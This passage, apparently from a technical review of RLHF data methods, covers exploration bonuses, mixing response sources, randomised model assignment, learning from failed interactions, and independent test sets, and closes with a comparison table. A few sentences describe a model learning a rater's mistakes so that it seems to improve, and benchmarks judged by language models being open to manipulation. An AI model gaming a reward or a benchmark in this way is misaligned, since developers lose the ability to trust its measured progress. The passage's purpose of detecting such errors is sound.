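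The number of comparisons also includes a large hidden factor, exp(4R), where R is the highest possible score. This factor is about 55 when R is 1 and about 9 million when R is 4. Xie and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees based on the Bradley–Terry formula also grow exponentially with R. The theorem also assumes that raters follow that formula, that the model can represent the best policy, and that training finds the exact minimum of the new objective. Xie and colleagues expect that minimum to become harder to find as β falls, which is when exploration is most needed.

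The experiment is much less decisive than the theorem. It consisted of three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a preference model as the rater.

| Benchmark | Online DPO | With exploration |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, win rate) | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Arena-Hard (chat, win rate) | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.9% | 76.0% |

Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change the chat results by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either lead. After the first round, the exploring model was slightly behind on both chat benchmarks. The experiment also used three rounds of large batches, which differs from the theorem's setting, and benchmark averages can't show whether the model found good responses that ordinary sampling would have missed.

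Later work tries to direct exploration more precisely. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that some existing bonuses can fail to push the policy towards uncertain responses when the objective includes a KL penalty. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang (2026) points out that many bonuses rely on averages over the current policy's responses, which are hard to estimate from limited data, so the policy can abandon a promising kind of response too early. Zhang instead calculates an uncertainty bonus from all past comparisons and reports better results than strong alternatives on several benchmarks.

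The largest reported reduction in comparisons is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), where an online method needed fewer than 20,000 to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The method combines exploration with a network that estimates its own uncertainty and a small positive adjustment to every reward. Unlike the offline method, it also collects labels during training, so the tenfold reduction is the combined effect of all these differences. The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons.

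Developers can use the same idea to choose which pairs to send to raters. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) found that this made reward models more accurate when labels were limited. The tests used a simulated rater and mostly measured the reward model, so they don't establish that the final policy would be better.

### Mixing responses from different models

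A simpler way to widen coverage is to label responses from other models alongside the policy's own. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), Li and Khashabi tested when this helps by training with DPO throughout and changing only the source of the responses. The on-policy responses came from the model before preference training, and the off-policy ones came from a pool of models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4. A large reward model labelled all of them.

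Whether on-policy or off-policy data worked better depended on the task. For Llama 3.1 8B, on-policy data gave a win rate 5.7 percentage points higher in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in coding. Off-policy data was better by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi found that longer responses didn't explain the pattern.

An equal mix of the two sources gave better overall results than either source alone, with the same total number of comparisons. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

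| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy only | 27.9% | 14.2% |
| On-policy only | 27.3% | 15.2% |
| Half of each | 29.4% | 20.6% |

The pattern was similar on a second data set. Equal shares also did better than the other proportions that Li and Khashabi tried.

Variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. Sampling more randomly from the policy made its responses more varied, but its win rate fell slightly, from 26.9 to 26.2 per cent. Asking the model to write different answers reduced the win rate to 21.4 per cent. Both methods made the responses worse as well as more varied. Keeping only the best 40 per cent of the off-policy data improved the mixture further. Developers therefore need other models that produce good responses their own model misses.

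These experiments cover one stage of training, with a reward model as the rater and another language model as the judge. They don't show whether an equal mixture would remain best over repeated rounds. Li and Khashabi also caution that they could test only a small part of the possible training settings, and that people can manipulate benchmarks judged by language models.

### Randomising which model users get

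When users choose their own model, the ratings in a company's logs reflect both the model's quality and the tastes of the people who chose it. Suppose 30 per cent of users like short answers. They approve of 90 per cent of model A's concise answers and 50 per cent of model B's detailed ones. The other 70 per cent of users approve of 50 per cent of A's answers and 70 per cent of B's. If nine in ten users in each group choose the model they approve of more often, approval in the logs will be 82 per cent for A and 69 per cent for B. If the company assigned models at random, approval would be 62 per cent for A and 64 per cent for B.

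Random assignment removes this bias, but a small experiment is imprecise. With 100 users per model, the difference in approval has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, far too large to detect a 2-point gap. The company would need about 4,700 users per model to reduce the standard error to 1 point.

In *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), Jin and Syrgkanis combine a small experiment with two cheaper sources, which are a large log and a simulator that runs every model on saved prompts. They prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to work out how well each model would do:

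value of model A on prompt x = average of r*(x, m) over the responses m that A writes,

where r*(x, m) is the average rating of response m to prompt x in the experiment. The experiment shows how users rate different responses, and the simulator shows which responses each model gives. The log isn't needed to remove the bias. Its role is to make the estimates more precise.

This works only if a user's tastes affect the response through the saved prompt alone, which rules out long conversations in which the user keeps steering the model. The model must also affect ratings only through its responses, which would not hold if a user gave higher ratings because they trust a brand. Ratings must mean the same thing in the log and the experiment, and the experiment must include responses like those in the simulation.

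Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log. One, called cross-validated causal inference, fits a single model to both data sets by minimising

(1 − λ) × error on the experiment + λ × error on the log.

It chooses λ by checking predictions against experimental ratings held out of training, so λ should be small if the log is misleading.

They tested the methods on 48 news articles. Twenty models summarised each article, and a language model scored the summaries. They simulated the users, their tastes and their choices of model. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 to 1, where regret is the average loss in quality from recommending a model that isn't the best for the article.

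| Log size | Randomised ratings | Experiment only | Experiment and log combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were 20 randomised ratings, but not when there were 200. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the results for the experiment alone differ between the two log sizes (0.0170 and 0.0140) even though that method doesn't use the log's ratings.

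Using the log alone worked about as well as combining it with the experiment, so the simulated users' choices can't have distorted the recommendations much. When Jin and Syrgkanis changed the scoring to reward only near-perfect summaries, the experiment alone had the lowest average regret, at 0.038 compared with 0.042 for the combination. A company needs some randomised ratings to find out which case applies to its own log.

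### Learning from failures as well as successes

Many companies fine-tune their models on the interactions that went well and discard the rest. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) measured what this loses. A small language model sorted customers' messages to a bank, choosing one of ten options for each. The log recorded the model's choice, the probability of that choice, and whether it was right, but not the correct option when the model was wrong.

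Yuan's method uses both outcomes by minimising the average of

(r − p)²,

where r is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and p is the probability that the model being trained gives that choice. A success raises p and a failure lowers it. Yuan also repeated the experiment on messages labelled with one of six emotions. The table gives accuracy after training on 5,000 logged choices.

| Training data | Bank messages | Emotions |
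|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Successes only | 90.5% | 61.5% |
| Successes and failures | 93.1% | 82.7% |
| The correct answer for every message | 94.6% | 87.1% |

The benefit was much larger on the emotion task, where discarding failures meant losing the 53 per cent of logged choices that were wrong. Training only on successes also favours cases that the starting model already handles well, and it made the new model overconfident. When that model was at least 95 per cent confident about a bank message, it was wrong about 6 per cent of the time. A model trained with failures included reached that confidence less often, but was then wrong only 1.4 per cent of the time.

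Weighting by propensity did not help, as one would expect here, because the choice depended only on the message and known probabilities. The logging model also picked an option at random a tenth of the time, so every option had some chance of being chosen. This randomness was useful in itself because 58 per cent of the failures on the bank messages came from options that weren't the model's first choice.

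Feedback can also be wrong. When Yuan reversed 30 per cent of the recorded outcomes and trained for the full number of steps, accuracy on the bank messages fell to 73.4 per cent, below the starting model's. Stopping training when predictions on log entries not used for training no longer improved limited the loss of accuracy to about 4 points.

Yuan states the limits explicitly. The feedback was simulated from known answers, there were only two tasks, and training on successes alone was run with a single seed. The starting model also produced the log, and a different logging model would have left a different set of successes. Two language models checked samples of the data and found problems with 12 and 14 per cent of the bank labels and with 32 and 40 per cent of the emotion labels.

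The results apply only partly to chatbots. In Yuan's tasks, a success identifies the one correct answer, but a user liking an essay doesn't show that it is the best one the model could write. Yuan's log also has an outcome for every choice, whereas most chatbot users never rate a response, and treating their silence as failure would bring back Meta's problem with Love reactions. The principle is safest where the system can detect failures automatically, as with the broken tool calls that Cursor stopped discarding.

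### Independent checks and records

If the same rater supplies the training labels and judges the result, a model that learns the rater's mistakes will appear to have improved. Most of the tests by Ackermann and colleagues have this weakness because they use one reward model for both. Li and Khashabi used different models to label and to judge, which is better, though the models may share biases.

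A stronger check is a fixed set of comparisons that people have labelled and developers never use for training. Since the responses and labels stay the same from round to round, any change in accuracy must come from the reward model. The set should include responses from several sources, especially kinds that the current policy rarely gives. For example, if developers wrote 200 test pairs that included the earlier rare response, the reward model would predict that it wins 88 per cent of the time, while raters would choose it only about half the time. The standard error would be 3.5 points, so the mistake would be obvious.

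The policy may start producing kinds of responses that a fixed set doesn't contain, so developers also need fresh labels on the latest responses. If they choose among many reward models by their scores on the same set, they gradually overfit their choices to it.

Developers can interpret either kind of test better if they know where their data came from. A useful record for each training example would list the model version and settings that produced it, who or what labelled it, and which filters it passed. Developers should also count the examples that filters removed. With such records, OpenAI could have searched its fine-tuning data for responses written by models trained on the faulty goblin reward. Developers could also measure how much of their data came from people, since human data limits how far a model's own labels can amplify an error.

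Some corrections are impossible without these records. Ackermann and colleagues' method can calculate its weights only if developers know how likely the original model was to write each response. Developers who kept that model can calculate these probabilities later, which took about 10 minutes in one experiment, but they usually can't do so for responses from another company's model. Failures like these are the main argument for keeping records and running independent tests, since there is little evidence comparing projects that did so with projects that didn't.

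### Which remedies work together

Caution and exploration conflict because a pessimistic reward subtracts a multiple of a score's uncertainty, while an exploration bonus adds a multiple of it. If both are applied to the same policy with equal strength, they cancel out. Developers can avoid this by using two policies, an exploratory one that writes responses for paid raters and a cautious one that serves users. This separation is harder when users are the raters, because they then receive the uncertain responses.

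Reweighting can undo the benefit of varied data. The current policy may almost never produce a response that came from another model, so the full weights would nearly remove that response from training. The effect depends on the reward model's capacity. In the earlier example about detail, reweighting would help the reward model that can fit only a straight line but harm the one that can fit a curve.

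Other methods are easier to combine. Mixing sources works well with keeping old comparisons and restarting the policy between rounds. Random assignment makes a large log safer to use, and records of where data came from help with every other method. Those records and a modest human-labelled test set are a sensible place to start, because developers may otherwise be unable to tell whether a more elaborate correction has worked.

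| Remedy | Fault addressed | Main assumption | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting old comparisons | Reward model fits the old policy's responses | Old data include the relevant responses, with known probabilities | About a fifth more computing time in one test | Good results with simulated raters, but mostly from moving the KL reference |
| KL penalty or pessimistic reward | Overrated unfamiliar responses | Distance or disagreement signals error | Good unfamiliar responses stay undiscovered | Fairly strong for limiting overestimates; no help with underestimates |
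| Exploration | Good responses that nobody has labelled | Raters can judge unusual responses reliably | New labels, some on poor responses | Strong theory under strict assumptions; small or bundled gains in experiments |
| Mixing sources | Narrow range of responses | Other models give good responses that the policy misses | Access to other models, plus labels | Consistent across two models and two data sets, with automated raters |
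| Random assignment of models | Users' tastes affect which model they rate | Models affect ratings only through their responses | Some users get a model they wouldn't choose | Strong in principle; benefit of adding logs tested only with simulated users |
| Learning from failures | Training only on past successes | Recorded outcomes are mostly right | Little, if the log already records failures | Clear gains on two classification tasks with simulated feedback |
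| Independent tests and records | Errors shared by training and evaluation | Test labels are sound and cover rare responses | Human labelling and careful record-keeping | Sound reasoning, little direct testing |
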